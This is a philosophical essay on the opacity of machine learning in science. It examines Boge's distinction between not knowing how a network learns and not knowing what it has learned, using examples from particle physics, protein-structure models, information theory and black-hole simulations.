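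The first claim may be true of the sources of the opacity without being true of the opacity itself. Gradient descent in ridge regression starts from random weights, depends on its data and usually has feedback between the weights. Xu and colleagues could still prove when the model would start to generalise, because they described the training at a higher level than the individual weights. *In Which Ways Is Machine Learning Opaque?* (Beisbart 2026) counts the current lack of informative higher-level descriptions of machine learning models among the causes of their opacity, alongside the unknown elements in Humphreys's definition. New theory could supply such descriptions even if nobody followed all the steps.

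Stein and Raidl recommend looking for the right level of description. In their predator–prey example, biologists cannot write a formula for each animal's hunts but can write one for the sizes of the two populations. Research on grokking has begun to take the same approach. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) tests whether the measured speeds of learning predict the model size at which grokking begins. Researchers have also gained some control over when grokking happens, and *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) reports that amplifying the slowly changing part of the gradient can make it happen more than 50 times sooner.

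If changing one weight early in training can lead a network to a different solution, training a large network may be the only way to find out its exact final weights.

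## What-opacity: not knowing what a network has learned

What-opacity is not knowing which features of the data are behind a network's success. Anyone who has trained a network can look up all its final weights and still not know what it has learned from the data. In *The Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Scientific Knowledge*, Boge asks what an AI system actually learns, and an answer would name those features.

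Boge defines what-opacity by specifying each term in Humphreys's definition. The person is nearly anyone in science today, including the computer scientists who build networks. The unknown elements are the features the network uses to tell one case from another, which are often complex and not specified in advance. They are epistemically relevant because the network's success depends on them and because they are the best clue to what produced the data. The process is training, as it is for how-opacity, so Boge describes the two as dimensions of one problem.

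Boge rejects the alternative of choosing the process in the world that produced the data, because scientists never know what lies behind new data until they have an explanation, whether or not they use a network.

A feature is still an odd element of a training process, since the training log has no entry for it. But the data did guide the lamp network's training, since the output weights settled at (1, −2) because those values fit the pattern in the four cases. We can count that pattern as an element only if "element" includes the reasons for a process's steps, as it did for the false friction in the spring program.

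### Elements that stand for nothing

Boge's concern about what-opacity is related to his view that a trained network, as a model, is a function from inputs to outputs that captures a pattern in the data. He sets aside the ideas that networks are crude models of brains and that their training models human learning, because neither would help anyone understand proteins or particle collisions.

The symbols x, γ and ω all take on new meanings when scientists apply the spring equation to a chemical. If someone uses the sum network for two diodes in a circuit instead of two switches on a wall, only the inputs and the output get new meanings, and the weights have no meaning in either case. Boge calls such models "c-instrumental", or content-free, because most of their elements need no meaning for the model to predict well.

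Neural networks are not the only example. In the late nineteenth century Johannes Rydberg found a formula that gives the wavelengths λ of the light that hydrogen emits:

1/λ = R(1/n₁² − 1/n₂²)

R is a measured constant, and n₁ and n₂ are whole numbers. For n₁ = 2 and n₂ = 3, the formula gives about 656 nanometres, the wavelength of hydrogen's red line. The formula predicts the lines without explaining them, and at first n₁ and n₂ only numbered them. In 1913 Niels Bohr's model of the atom explained the lines, and the two numbers came to stand for orbits of the electron.

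A model can be unrealistic without being content-free. In Schelling's chessboard model of segregation, the squares stand for homes and the counters for people, who move if too few of their neighbours are like them. No city works this way, but because the squares and counters stand for something, a reader can follow how even a mild preference produces segregation, and see that segregation could arise without institutional racism. The spring program's false friction value is also unrealistic but not content-free, since a number can misstate the friction only if it stands for friction.

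Boge draws on the philosopher Henk de Regt, who holds that people understand a mechanism through a model only if the model gives them suitable concepts. An unrealistic model can provide such concepts, but Boge argues that a content-free model cannot provide them alone.

### Three steps to understanding

Boge still thinks that scientists can use networks to understand the world, if they take three steps:

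1. Before training, they give the inputs and the output a meaning (step I).
2. They establish what the trained model represents (step II).
3. They use background knowledge to connect this to the mechanisms that produced the data (step III).

For the lamp, step I is deciding that 1 stands for "up" and "lit". Step II is recognizing that the output follows the "exclusive or" pattern and working out whether the network uses the total of the settings or the distance between them. Step III takes some knowledge of electricity. Two wires run between the switches, each switch connects to one of them at a time, and the lamp lights when both switches connect to the same wire.

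What-opacity is ignorance at step II. Someone who knows that the network uses the total but not how the lamp is wired is stuck at step III, as scientists ordinarily are when they have found a pattern but not yet explained it.

Step II can be done more or less thoroughly, though, and it is incomplete in Boge's own example from particle physics. Physicists train a network on simulated collisions labelled "signal" (a new particle) or "background" (no new particle). Its output then approximates a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the data are with and without the new particle. Boge treats this interpretation of the output as step II. But a physicist can know what the output represents without knowing which features of a collision determine it, and what-opacity concerns those features.

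### Which features pick out a new particle?

New particles decay almost immediately, so a detector records only what they decay into. Baldi, Sadowski and Whiteson (2014), in *Searching for Exotic Particles in High-Energy Physics with Deep Learning*, simulated collisions in which a hypothetical heavy Higgs boson decays in stages, and others in which a pair of top quarks decays into the same kinds of particles. They trained several methods to distinguish the two kinds of collision.

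Some versions of each method received 21 low-level features, mostly the momenta of the particles that reach the detector. Others received seven high-level features that physicists had devised, which are masses of possible intermediate particles. If a particle A decays into B and C, then, in units where the speed of light is 1,

(mass of A)² = (energy of B + energy of C)² − |momentum of B + momentum of C|²

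For example, if two very light particles with 60 units of energy each fly off in opposite directions, the particle they came from has a mass of 120, because their momenta cancel. If they fly off at right angles, the mass is about 85. The masses therefore add no new measurements, but a method has to combine the low-level features in a complicated way to get them.

The score in the table is the probability that a method ranks a random signal collision above a random background collision, so guessing would score 0.5. The shallow network had one hidden layer of 300 units, and the deep network had five layers with 300 units in each hidden layer.

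| Method | Low-level features | High-level features | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted decision trees | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Shallow network | 0.733 | 0.777 | 0.816 |
| Deep network | 0.880 | 0.800 | 0.885 |

Adding the masses to the low-level features raised the shallow network's score by 0.083 but the deep network's by only 0.005. Baldi and colleagues inferred that deep networks automatically discover the information the masses contain, and Boge uses this as a leading example of something a network may have learned without anyone knowing.

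The scores show that the deep network hardly needed the masses as inputs, but not that it calculated them. It might have used other combinations of the measurements that work as well, just as the sum and difference networks give the same answers from different features. In a separate test, Baldi and colleagues trained deep networks to calculate the seven masses from the low-level features, and the networks did so fairly accurately. This makes it more plausible that the original network did something similar, but does not establish it.

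The shallow network did worse partly because of its size. With 1,000 hidden units, it scored 0.788 on the low-level features. Increasing the number further to 10,000 raised the score only to 0.790, even though the network then had more parameters than the largest deep one.

The advantage of depth also varied with the task. In a second set of simulations, the signal was a pair of hypothetical supersymmetric particles whose decay products partly escape the detector. On the low-level features, the shallow network scored 0.867 and the best deep network 0.876, so there was apparently much less for a deep network to find in this task. Boge describes the other methods as depending heavily on the high-level features, but this is true only of the Higgs task.

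The masses are also a slightly awkward example of unknown features, since physicists had defined them beforehand. A better example is whatever raised the deep network's score from 0.800 on the masses alone to 0.880 on the low-level features. Baldi and colleagues looked at which collisions the networks accepted when set to reject 90 percent of the background. A shallow network that used the masses mostly accepted collisions with masses close to those expected from the signal. The deep network accepted such collisions too, but also some with quite different masses. They thought the deep network had probably found other ways to rule out background, but they did not identify them.

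### What the first AlphaFold used

Boge's other main example is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the amino acids in the chain are called residues. *Improved protein structure prediction using potentials from deep learning* (Senior, Evans and colleagues, 2020) describes the first AlphaFold, whose network predicts the distances between residues from the protein's sequence and statistics from related proteins. For example, if two positions tend to change together across related proteins, the residues there are probably in contact. A separate program then searches for a shape that fits the predicted distances. In a 2018 competition, AlphaFold predicted accurate shapes for 24 of 43 difficult protein segments, compared with 14 for the next best entry.

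Senior and colleagues used integrated gradients to find out which inputs mattered. This method gradually moves the input from a blank starting point to its actual value and adds up how much each part of the input changes the output along the way. They applied it to the predicted distances for five pairs of residues in one protein. Four of the pairs were in contact, and for these the most influential inputs all concerned the secondary structure around the pair (local shapes such as helices and strands). Senior and colleagues suggested that the network makes intermediate predictions and uses them to refine the final one. Boge concluded that the network uses information about these substructures that is present in the amino-acid data but not obvious from it.

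The small number of cases weakens this evidence, and so does the way the network was trained. Senior and colleagues also trained it to predict secondary structure, using labels. The labels had only a small weight in the loss, but they mean that the network did not have to discover secondary structure on its own.

Integrated gradients also shows only part of what a network has learned, as the lamp networks illustrate. With both switches down as the starting point, the method attributes the whole output to one switch when only that switch is up, and nothing to either when both are up. The results are the same for the sum network and the difference network. A map of influential inputs can therefore be correct without showing what feature the network computes from them.

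### Charge and distance in later protein models

Its successor AlphaFold2 predicted structures far more accurately. Boge mentions that there are now over 200 million predicted structures, compared with roughly 300,000 known from experiments. Boge adds that it is still an open question why a protein folds as it does. Researchers have learned more about what such models use to make their predictions.

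Lu, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *Two Stages of Folding*, studied ESMFold, Boltz-1 and OpenFold, a reimplementation of AlphaFold2. Each model has a list of numbers for every residue and another for every pair of residues, and updates them in dozens of successive blocks of layers. The researchers ran a model on a protein with a hairpin, in which two neighbouring strands lie side by side, and copied the numbers for that region into a run on a protein with helices. They also did the reverse. When they copied both kinds of numbers in every block, the model predicted the copied shape in about 40 percent of roughly 10,000 attempts. When they copied only one kind in a single block, copying the residue numbers worked only in early blocks, and copying the pair numbers worked only in later ones.

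They next asked what information the numbers carried. In the early blocks, they averaged the numbers for positively charged residues and subtracted the average for negatively charged ones. When they added this difference to the numbers for one helix and subtracted it from those for its neighbour, as if to give the two opposite charges, all three models predicted hairpins in some cases. The facing strands of natural hairpins often have opposite charges, which attract each other. When they instead gave both strands of an existing hairpin the same charge in ESMFold, the model placed the strands about a nanometre farther apart.

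In the later blocks, a weighted sum of the numbers for a pair of residues gave a good estimate of the distance between them. Shifting the numbers towards a shorter distance also produced hairpins.

Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Structure, Not Sequence*, searched ESMFold without deciding in advance which features to look for. They trained sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a long list of numbers as a combination of a few items from a learned dictionary. The dictionaries had thousands of items, with at most 16 active at a time. A language model then named each item based on where in proteins it was most active. Simon and Zou, and Adams and colleagues, had already applied the technique in 2025 to ESM-2, the protein language model that supplies ESMFold with its input.

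Liu and colleagues found that ESM-2 already provides most of the information about single residues, while the rest of ESMFold computes how residues relate to each other. When they added the dictionary items to ESM-2's numbers, the score for predicting which residues are in contact rose by 0.318, on the same scale as the particle physics scores.

The intervention experiments are much stronger evidence than AlphaFold's attribution maps, because Lu and colleagues changed a supposed feature and observed the predicted effect. But they studied only short stretches of protein, and some of their altered structures were physically impossible. Charge also depends on the type of residue, which is part of the input. The model could have responded as it did because it had learned which residues tend to face each other in hairpins, without learning anything about electrical forces. Finding distance in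 ESMFold's internal numbers is less surprising, since some of its training losses are calculated directly from those numbers.

### Does anything inside a network have content?

These results bear on Boge's premise that networks are content-free. He was aware of a similar challenge from image recognition, where researchers can match some hidden units to edges or colours. Such matches might suggest that the network has developed an internal model of the patterns in its data, and that people could gain understanding directly from this model. Boge replies that models are tools used by thinking, conscious agents, and he doubts that networks are such agents. In his view, the internal model does not exist unless scientists construct it themselves, and talk of one is a metaphor for the fact that interpreting a network can suggest new models.

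This reply is consistent, but it makes the content of any model depend on what its users do. On this view, γ stands for friction because physicists use it that way, and the difference between the two averages stands for charge once biologists use it to predict how a structure will change. Rydberg's n₁ and n₂ acquired content in a similar way in 1913.

"Content-free" could therefore mean that a model predicts well without anyone having given its elements a meaning, which remains true of ESMFold. It could also mean that the elements have no meaning to be found, which now looks false for at least some combinations of ESMFold's internal numbers. Boge's definition requires only the first, weaker claim. That claim implies that a good prediction does not come with an explanation, but not that researchers will fail to find one inside the network.

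Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, argues that people are often confused about representation in neural networks because the word has two senses. In neuroscience and AI research, a pattern of activity is a representation if it has an identifiable effect on behaviour. In the philosophy of science, an element of a model represents something if it corresponds to an aspect of the target system. Duede accepts that networks represent their targets in the second sense, because their inputs and outputs stand for things such as a person's height and weight. But he thinks they do so only as highly idealised models, and that we have no good reason to match their hidden units and weights to individual aspects of the target.

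One of his reasons is that the usual evidence fits too many interpretations. Suppose a map of the parts of a photograph that influenced a network's classification highlights an eagle's beak and eyes. This suggests that the network recognises eagles by these features, but networks often rely on accidental regularities, such as the blurry backgrounds of wildlife photographs, and the map may not reveal whether this one does.

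Duede's other reason is that networks spread information across many units. If every unit contributes to everything the network represents, retraining the network changes what each unit does, whether or not a new example is added. He therefore sees no reason to expect a single unit to have a definite meaning.

The experiments on protein models partly answer both points. Changing the supposed charge and checking whether the structure responds as it should is a much stricter test than looking at a map. The three models also differ in design and training, yet Lu and colleagues could translate the numbers for pairs from OpenFold and Boltz-1 into ESMFold's with a simple linear formula. When they inserted translated numbers from a hairpin into a single block of ESMFold, up to about 15 percent of attempts with OpenFold's numbers and 10 percent with Boltz-1's produced a hairpin, compared with 22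 percent with ESMFold's own. The role of a single unit may well be arbitrary, as Duede argues, but a combination of many units carries much the same information in all three models.

None of this makes ESMFold what Duede calls a fine-grained model, since that would require a meaning for a large proportion of its units and weights. A dictionary item also does not always have the meaning that its name suggests. Liu and colleagues, citing 2025 work by Makelov, Lange and Nanda, note that an item can respond very selectively to one property without the network using it. They therefore also tested some of the connections between items by intervening in ESMFold as it ran.

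### Humphreys's representational opacity

Humphreys thought that networks have internal representations that people may be unable to read. Ratti (2026) explains in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* that Humphreys called this "representational opacity" in 2021. Humphreys regarded the representations in deep networks as implicit, because working out what they refer to takes further inferences, many of which nobody knows how to make. He also regarded them as distributed, because many units together represent one feature and each unit helps to represent many features.

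The lamp networks show the difference between local and distributed representation. In the sum network, the hidden unit h₁ equals the sum of the two settings, so one unit represents the whole feature. In the difference network, one hidden unit is positive only if the first setting is higher, and the other only if the second is higher. The sum of these two units always equals the distance between the settings, but neither unit always equals it on its own.

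For Humphreys, the problem is that people cannot read a network's content, whereas Boge denies that it has any until someone supplies it. What-opacity does not depend on which of them is right, because a feature in Boge's sense is a property of the data. The difference network's output depends on the distance between the settings whether or not we say that its hidden units represent that distance.

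Ratti objects that representational opacity is a problem only for some purposes. Biologists who want to explain a cancer have to match the parts of a model to biological entities and processes, which is practically impossible for a large network. Biologists who only want to sort tumours into types can compare the network's classes with clinical and laboratory measurements. The opacity does less harm in this case, but the biologists still do not know which features the network uses.

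In 2017 Alvarado and Humphreys raised the possibility that some representations match no familiar concept and will remain unknowable. The protein studies cannot rule this out, because their methods favour features that already have names. Lu and colleagues looked for charge using residues whose charges were already known. Liu and colleagues required the language model to place every dictionary item for single residues in one of seven categories that biologists already use, such as "burial" or "functional site".

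## Whether the two kinds are independent, and whether simulations have both

Boge also claims that what-opacity is independent of how-opacity and is found only in deep learning. If the two kinds were not independent, research on how networks learn would eventually also reveal what they have learned. If simulations had both kinds, neural networks would raise no new problem for scientists.

### Disjoint sets of variables

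Boge starts from the idea that two aspects of opacity are independent if people can address them independently. He compares the total opacity of a process to a quantity that depends on two variables, where someone can hold one fixed and study the other. He then counts two aspects as independent if people can address them with two sets of variables that have no member in common and that refer to different features of the process.

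For a neural network, some variables describe the method, such as the weights, biases and choice of non-linear function, and others describe the task, such as particle masses or protein substructures. Boge's argument therefore requires only one study that addresses how-opacity with variables of the method alone, and one that addresses what-opacity with variables of the task alone. He grants that many studies address both kinds at once.

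### Measuring information during training

His example for how-opacity is an experiment by Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*. They treated each layer as a whole and measured its mutual information with the input and with the label. Mutual information is how much knowing one thing tells a person about another, in bits, or answers to yes-or-no questions. Let H(X) be the number of bits it takes to identify the input X, and H(X|T) the number that someone who already knows the state T of a layer still needs on average. Then

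I(X; T) = H(X) − H(X|T)

The lamp has four switch settings. If they are equally likely, it takes two yes-or-no questions to identify one, so H(X) = 2. In the sum network, both lit settings give the hidden units the values 1 and 0. These values occur half the time, and someone who sees them needs one more question to find out which switch is up. H(X|T) is therefore half a bit, and the layer carries 1.5 bits about the switches. It also carries the full 1 bit needed to tell whether the lamp is lit.

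Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained small networks on 12 binary inputs, which represented points on a sphere and had 4,096 possible patterns. The networks had up to seven hidden layers and used tanh, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. Training went through two phases from each of 50 random starts. The layers gained information about the label during the first few hundred passes through the training data, then lost information about the input over thousands more passes, which Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby called compression. They attributed compression to the randomness of the usual training method, which estimates the slopes of the error from small random batches of examples, and believed that compression largely explained why networks do well on new cases.

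Boge points out that the inputs and labels stayed fixed in this experiment and could have stood for many different things. The measurements described only the layers and how they changed. The lamp networks support his point. In the difference network, the two dark settings both give hidden values of 0 and 0, while each lit setting has values of its own. That layer, like the other network's hidden layer, carries 1.5 bits about the switches and 1 bit about the lamp. The two networks use different features, but nobody could tell them apart by these measurements.

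### A dispute about the two phases

Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, reproduced the two phases with the original code. When they replaced tanh with max(·, 0), the function in the lamp networks, the compression disappeared. They traced the compression to how Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby had measured information. When a network adds no noise, a layer with continuous values generally has infinite mutual information with a continuous input. To get a finite number, Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby had sorted each unit's output into 30 equal intervals between −1 and 1.

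Suppose a tanh unit receives 0.5, 1 and 2 for three different inputs. Its outputs are 0.46, 0.76 and 0.96, which fall into three different intervals. If training quadruples the unit's weights, the outputs become 0.964, 0.9993 and 0.9999998, which all fall into the top interval. The measured information drops, although the unit still gives a different number for each input. This does not happen with max(·, 0), because its output has no upper limit.

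Saxe and colleagues also found similar compression when they used all the training data at every step, so randomness was not the main cause. Some of their networks did well on new cases without compressing, and others compressed without doing well.

Nothnagel and Geiger (2026), in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, avoided infinite values by studying units that output only 0 or 1. They showed that 10,000 test images give a reliable measure of the information only in layers of up to about ten units, a limit many earlier studies had exceeded. Most of their 375 networks compressed late in training, but those that compressed more did not consistently perform better on new cases. Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is Forgetting*, report that a language model with seven billion parameters showed expansion and then slow compression, while smaller models compressed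 little. They estimate information with a smoothed version of sorting into intervals, so their estimate may share some of the problems Saxe and colleagues found.

Boge mentions that the result depends on the non-linear function but considers this unimportant for his purposes. It matters somewhat more than he allows, because if the measured phases came mainly from the choice of intervals, the experiment would not help anyone understand how networks learn. But he could use Saxe and colleagues' explanation as his example instead, since it helps explain some of how training works and refers only to weights and non-linear functions.

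Another of their findings fits his division less well. In one experiment, only some of the inputs were relevant to the label. As the network learned, its hidden layer lost information about the irrelevant inputs, even though its total information about the input could keep rising. To discover this, Saxe and colleagues had to distinguish relevant from irrelevant inputs, a distinction about the task. Conklin and colleagues likewise use one measure for both purposes. They apply it to a model's whole input during training to describe how the model learns, and to a particular property of texts, such as whether people preferred them, to indicate what the model has retained. The same method can therefore address either kind of opacity, depending on which variables a researcher chooses.

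### Removing one quantity at a time

Boge's example of what-opacity also comes from particle physics. In *What is the Machine Learning?*, Chang, Cohen and Ostdiek (2017) simulated proton collisions that produce an electron and its antiparticle, a positron. The pair came from a hypothetical heavy particle called a Z′ boson in the signal and from a photon in the background. The networks had to distinguish signal from background using the energy and momentum of the electron and the positron.

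To find out which quantities mattered, Chang and colleagues use data planing, named after the woodworking technique. They choose a quantity, such as the mass of the particle that produced the pair, and weight each collision by the inverse of how common its mass is. If 900 signal collisions have masses in one range and 100 in another, each collision in the first range gets a weight of 1/900 and each in the second a weight of 1/100, so both ranges count equally. Once they have weighted the background collisions in the same way, mass no longer helps to separate signal from background. They then train a new network on the weighted data and see how far its score falls towards 0.5, the score for guessing.

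One version of the boson affected left-handed and right-handed particles equally (the terms describe how a particle spins relative to its motion). A network with three hidden layers scored 0.989 on the original data and 0.494 after the researchers removed the mass from it. The mass was the only information in the data that could be used to distinguish signal from background.

The other version affected only left-handed particles. After removing the mass, Chang and colleagues trained a network without hidden layers, which still scored 0.627. Its output had a correlation of 0.90 with the rapidity difference, a measure of how much faster the electron travelled along the beam than the positron. When they removed this as well, the score fell to 0.524, and a network with three hidden layers scored only 0.532. The two quantities therefore accounted for nearly all the information the networks could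 use.

Boge stresses that Chang and colleagues did not need to know how any network developed during training. They varied physical quantities and observed performance, both of which can be described without mentioning the network's design. They also compared networks with and without hidden layers to judge whether the remaining information was a weighted sum of the inputs, which does involve the design. But the falls in the score can be interpreted without that comparison.

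A more serious difficulty is that every score after planing belongs to a new network, so planing directly shows what information the data contain, not what the original network used. To infer what the original network used, Chang and colleagues assume that a deep enough network with enough training uses nearly all the information available. They have some evidence for this, since giving the deep network the mass as an extra input raised its score only from 0.9885 to 0.9890. But this is still an assumption about how well training works, so even the example Boge chose for its independence relies on some knowledge of the training method.

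Planing also cannot separate features that always occur together. In the four lamp cases, the total of the settings is 1 exactly when the distance between them is 1. Removing the information in either would remove the information in both and make the lamp unpredictable, whether the network had used the total or the distance. So planing can narrow down what a network has learned without identifying the feature it computes.

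### Separate methods and separate ignorance

Boge concludes that what-opacity cannot be reduced to how-opacity, but this does not follow even if both examples are as clean as he needs. A person can measure the temperature of a gas with a thermometer without mentioning any molecule, and a physicist could in principle track the molecules without using a thermometer. The sets of variables are disjoint, but the motion of the molecules fixes the temperature, and someone who knew all the motions could calculate it. Disjoint methods show that people can work on two problems separately, but not that a complete solution to one would leave the other unsolved.

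A complete record of a training run includes the final weights, which determine the output for every input and therefore which properties of the input the output depends on. Together with the data, the weights also determine which of these properties account for the network's success. Someone with an unlimited ability to calculate could work all this out from the record, without further experiments. In that sense, complete knowledge of the training and data would settle what the network had learned.

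For people, it usually would not. One reason is the lack of higher-level descriptions that Beisbart points out. A list of a billion weights contains no statement that the output depends on a mass. Another reason is that recognising a feature can take knowledge that is not in the record. Someone who was brilliant at calculation but knew no physics might find that a network's output depended on a certain combination of energies and momenta without knowing that this combination was the mass of a particle.

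How a network learned determines what it learned, but even someone with unlimited powers of calculation could not always work backwards from what it learned to how. If the hidden units of the sum network are held fixed and the learning rate is small enough, training brings the output weights to (1, −2) from any starting values. Someone who knows the finished network completely, and therefore knows everything about what it has learned, still cannot tell where training began.

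This one-way dependence is compatible with a weaker version of Boge's claim, that researchers can know a lot about how a network was trained while knowing little about its features, and vice versa. The lamp's training log and the dimmer tests are better evidence for this weaker claim than the choice of variables is.

Methods that mix the two sets of variables do not refute this version either. Boge mentions saliency maps, which use a network's weights to show which parts of an input matter, and observes that it sometimes helps to reduce how-opacity first. Suppose the dimmers are at 0.2 and 0.5. In the sum network, a small increase in either dimmer raises the output by the same amount. In the difference network, raising the second dimmer raises the output and raising the first lowers it. Anyone can calculate these slopes from the weights, and they distinguish the two features. However, the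 calculation uses only the finished network's weights and does not show how training produced them, so by Boge's definition it need not reduce how-opacity.

### Opacity outside deep learning

Boge says he knows of no counterpart to what-opacity in simulations or any other scientific models. The computer scientist Anders Søgaard challenged this in 2023 with a distinction of his own. A network is inference-opaque if experts who inspect it cannot say in general why it gives a certain output for a certain input. It is training-opaque if they cannot say in general how its parameters resulted from its training data. Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, describe this distinction and Boge's as related but not equivalent.

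Søgaard tests which properties of deep networks are enough to make a model opaque by adding one property to a small, transparent model and checking whether it becomes opaque. He begins with decision trees and naive Bayes classifiers. A decision tree is a series of nested conditions, such as "if it is red, then if it is a cylinder, answer 1". A naive Bayes classifier records how common each feature is in each class and combines these frequencies as if the features were unrelated.

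| Property added | Enough for inference-opacity? | Enough for training-opacity? |
|---|---|---|
| Size (very many parameters) | Yes | No |
| Continuity (values on a continuous scale) | No | No |
| Non-linearity | No | No |
| Instrumentality (parameters without a defined meaning) | No | No |
| Incrementality (learning from small batches in sequence) | No | Yes, unless the order of the data makes no difference |

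Size produces inference-opacity, because nobody can follow a tree with a million nested conditions. But any single parameter of a large naive Bayes classifier is still easy to explain, because it is a frequency that anyone can count in the data. Naive Bayes also uses continuous values, and even small decision trees are non-linear. One of Søgaard's example trees is easy to understand even though it has the same "exclusive or" pattern as the lamp. It gives the answer 1 for red cylinders and blue boxes and 0 for red boxes and blue cylinders.

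Instrumentality is close to what Boge means by calling a model content-free. Søgaard argues that people can understand quantities that combine several inputs, since they understand mass as volume times density, so a small tree that used such a quantity would remain transparent. For incrementality, he considers a network with only two parameters. If it were trained on a long sequence of random batches and nobody recorded their order, experts could not explain the parameters' final values.

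Boge thinks that a content-free model cannot provide understanding by itself, but he does not claim that we are always unable to tell which features such a model uses. The result for instrumentality therefore counts against him less than it may seem to. The lamp networks are content-free, and we know exactly which features they use, which suggests that what-opacity arises only when a model is also too large or complicated for people to read.

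Other learning methods can also produce models that are large, instrumental and incremental, like deep networks. Søgaard's example is online random forests, which are collections of decision trees that researchers update as new data arrive. He therefore denies that the opacity of deep networks is unique. He adds that if Boge is right about uniqueness, what-opacity must differ from inference-opacity, which researchers commonly attribute to other methods too. He does not try to explain the difference.

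A decision tree can be opaque in Boge's sense alone. Suppose a tree has to predict the output of the difference network for any dimmer settings, and each condition compares one dimmer with a fixed value. The tree can divide the possible settings into 100 squares, each 0.1 wide, and give one answer for each square. Its answers are then never off by more than 0.1. It needs 10,000 squares to be accurate to 0.01. Every condition is easy to read, but none involves the distance between the dimmers. A reader who did not already suspect that the distance mattered could easily miss it.

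Boge could reply that deep networks find more complicated features than other methods. In Baldi and colleagues' Higgs test, the deep network did make much better use of the low-level measurements than the boosted decision trees and shallow networks. But this would be a difference of degree, so what-opacity would be a problem for machine learning in general.

Søgaard goes further and suggests that no small model is inference-opaque. This seems too strong if size means the number of parameters, as it does for him. The population formula 4x(1 − x) has a single parameter, but nobody can see by inspecting it why two close starting values end up far apart after ten rounds. The number of steps can also make a model opaque, as Humphreys said of simulations.

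### What a simulation can pick up from data

Boge considered the objection that people may be equally ignorant of which properties of a simulation's starting data drive its success. He replied that a simulation's designers start from a concept of the target system, so everything that makes the starting values lead to certain results is in the algorithm rather than the data.

The same is true of a trained network, though, since its weights contain everything that leads from its inputs to its outputs. The information can also be in a model without anyone knowing it. A forecaster may know the equations of the weather model she runs but not know which property of today's atmosphere, a feature in Boge's sense, makes it predict a storm next week.

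The difference is that this feature of the weather model follows from equations that people wrote down, and was not learned from examples. A simulation that has learned nothing cannot have what-opacity, so to that extent Boge's claim about simulations is true by definition. The forecaster's problem is a different one, but it may be just as hard.

But people also adjust simulations to fit data. Suppose a programmer had found the spring program's false friction, γ = 0.4, by trying different numbers until the output matched measurements of a real spring with almost no friction. She might well conclude that the spring had friction, when the number made up for an error in the method. This would be what-opacity on a very small scale, because she would not know what her program had picked up from the data.

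She could find out by halving the time step and fitting γ again. The best value would fall to 0.2, whereas a value that represented real friction would stay nearly the same. She knows what to test because γ has an intended meaning, which may turn out to be wrong. A person who examines one weight of a large network usually has no intended meaning to test. Simulations with many adjusted parameters can therefore have some what-opacity, but their designers usually have more information to help them reduce it.

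### A black hole that no simulation fits

Doboszewski and Elder describe a simulation that is opaque in another way. The Event Horizon Telescope, a network of radio telescopes around the world, produced an image of Sagittarius A*, the supermassive black hole at the centre of our galaxy. Astronomers use simulations of hot plasma in strong gravity to interpret the image, though the image itself does not depend on them. In 2022 they tested these simulations against 11 observed facts. Five came from the telescope's data on the source's size and shape, four came from other observations, such as measurements of its brightness, and two concerned how much its light varies over time.

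None of the standard simulations passed all 11 tests, but two passed the nine that did not concern variability. The astronomers then changed some of the standard assumptions, for example by letting winds from nearby stars feed the black hole or by tilting the disk of plasma around it. Six of these simulations passed every test at first, but each failed at least one in longer runs.

The astronomers thought the simulations probably left out some of the physics. They could not rule out that one of the 11 facts was wrong, that they had applied one incorrectly, or that the simulations predicted one badly for numerical reasons. If the simulated light varied 30 percent less, many simulations of one type would fit the data, but it is not clear what would reduce the variation.

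Doboszewski and Elder adopt a definition of opacity that the philosopher Eric Winsberg proposed for climate models. On this definition, a model is opaque to the extent that modellers do not fully understand which features account for its successes and failures. Doboszewski and Elder call the simulations opaque because the astronomers do not know which assumption to change, or even whether the simulations are at fault, and not merely because the simulations failed.

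Winsberg's "features" are parts of the model, not properties of data that a model has learned to use, so this is not what-opacity. The astronomers know what their assumptions mean, such as those about the black hole's spin and the energy of the electrons, but they do not know which of them, if any, is false. Their problem is not how-opacity either, since nobody trained the simulations.

It also differs from Humphreys's kind of opacity. Suppose someone measures the position of the weight on the spring after 0.3 seconds and finds it at 0.85 centimetres, while the program gives 0.882. The exact solution is 0.834, so the time step explains why the program's figure is too high. The exact solution still differs from the measurement by 0.016 centimetres, so the friction term or the ruler may be wrong. The program is completely transparent, but we cannot tell which is wrong from its steps alone.

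Doboszewski and Elder attribute the opacity to the complexity of the simulations and of the modelling process. Complexity surely makes it harder to predict what changing an assumption would do. But they also report that simulations of the same kind reproduce the observations of M87*, the black hole in the galaxy M87, and that astronomers can identify a clear class of successful ones. These are presumably about as complex as the simulations of Sagittarius A*, so complexity alone cannot explain the difference. The successful simulations might also be opaque by Winsberg's definition, because two errors could be cancelling each other without anyone noticing.

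Beisbart notes that philosophers can use "opacity" for a whole range of difficulties with machine learning or reserve it for one central problem. If we use the word as broadly for simulations, those of Sagittarius A* are certainly opaque. But the astronomers' difficulty is partly a lack of evidence about the black hole and its surroundings, which they could not get by examining the program more closely. This lack is closer to what Sullivan calls link uncertainty.

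## Sullivan's argument that the link to the world matters more than opacity

Sullivan argues that scientists usually fail to understand the world through a neural network because of link uncertainty, which is uncertainty about how the model connects to the world, and that looking further into the network would not remove it. Astronomers are in a similar position with their simulations of Sagittarius A*, since they could read every line of the code without finding out which assumption about the black hole is false. *Digging deeper with deep learning?* describes the more familiar view that people can understand a target system through a model only if they can understand the model.

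### Coins on a checkerboard

Sullivan starts with Schelling's model of segregation, in which two kinds of coins stand for people of two races. In the version she describes, a coin moves to the nearest free square if more than 70 percent of its neighbours are of the other kind. A coin with eight neighbours stays if five of them differ from it and moves if six do. The board ends up segregated even though a coin can stay where most of its neighbours are of the other kind.

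One departure can cause another. Suppose an A coin has three A neighbours and five B neighbours, so 62.5 percent of its neighbours are B. If one of the As moves away and leaves an empty square, five of the seven remaining neighbours are B, or 71 percent, which is enough to make this coin move too. It keeps moving until enough of its neighbours are As, and its arrival adds one more A to that area.

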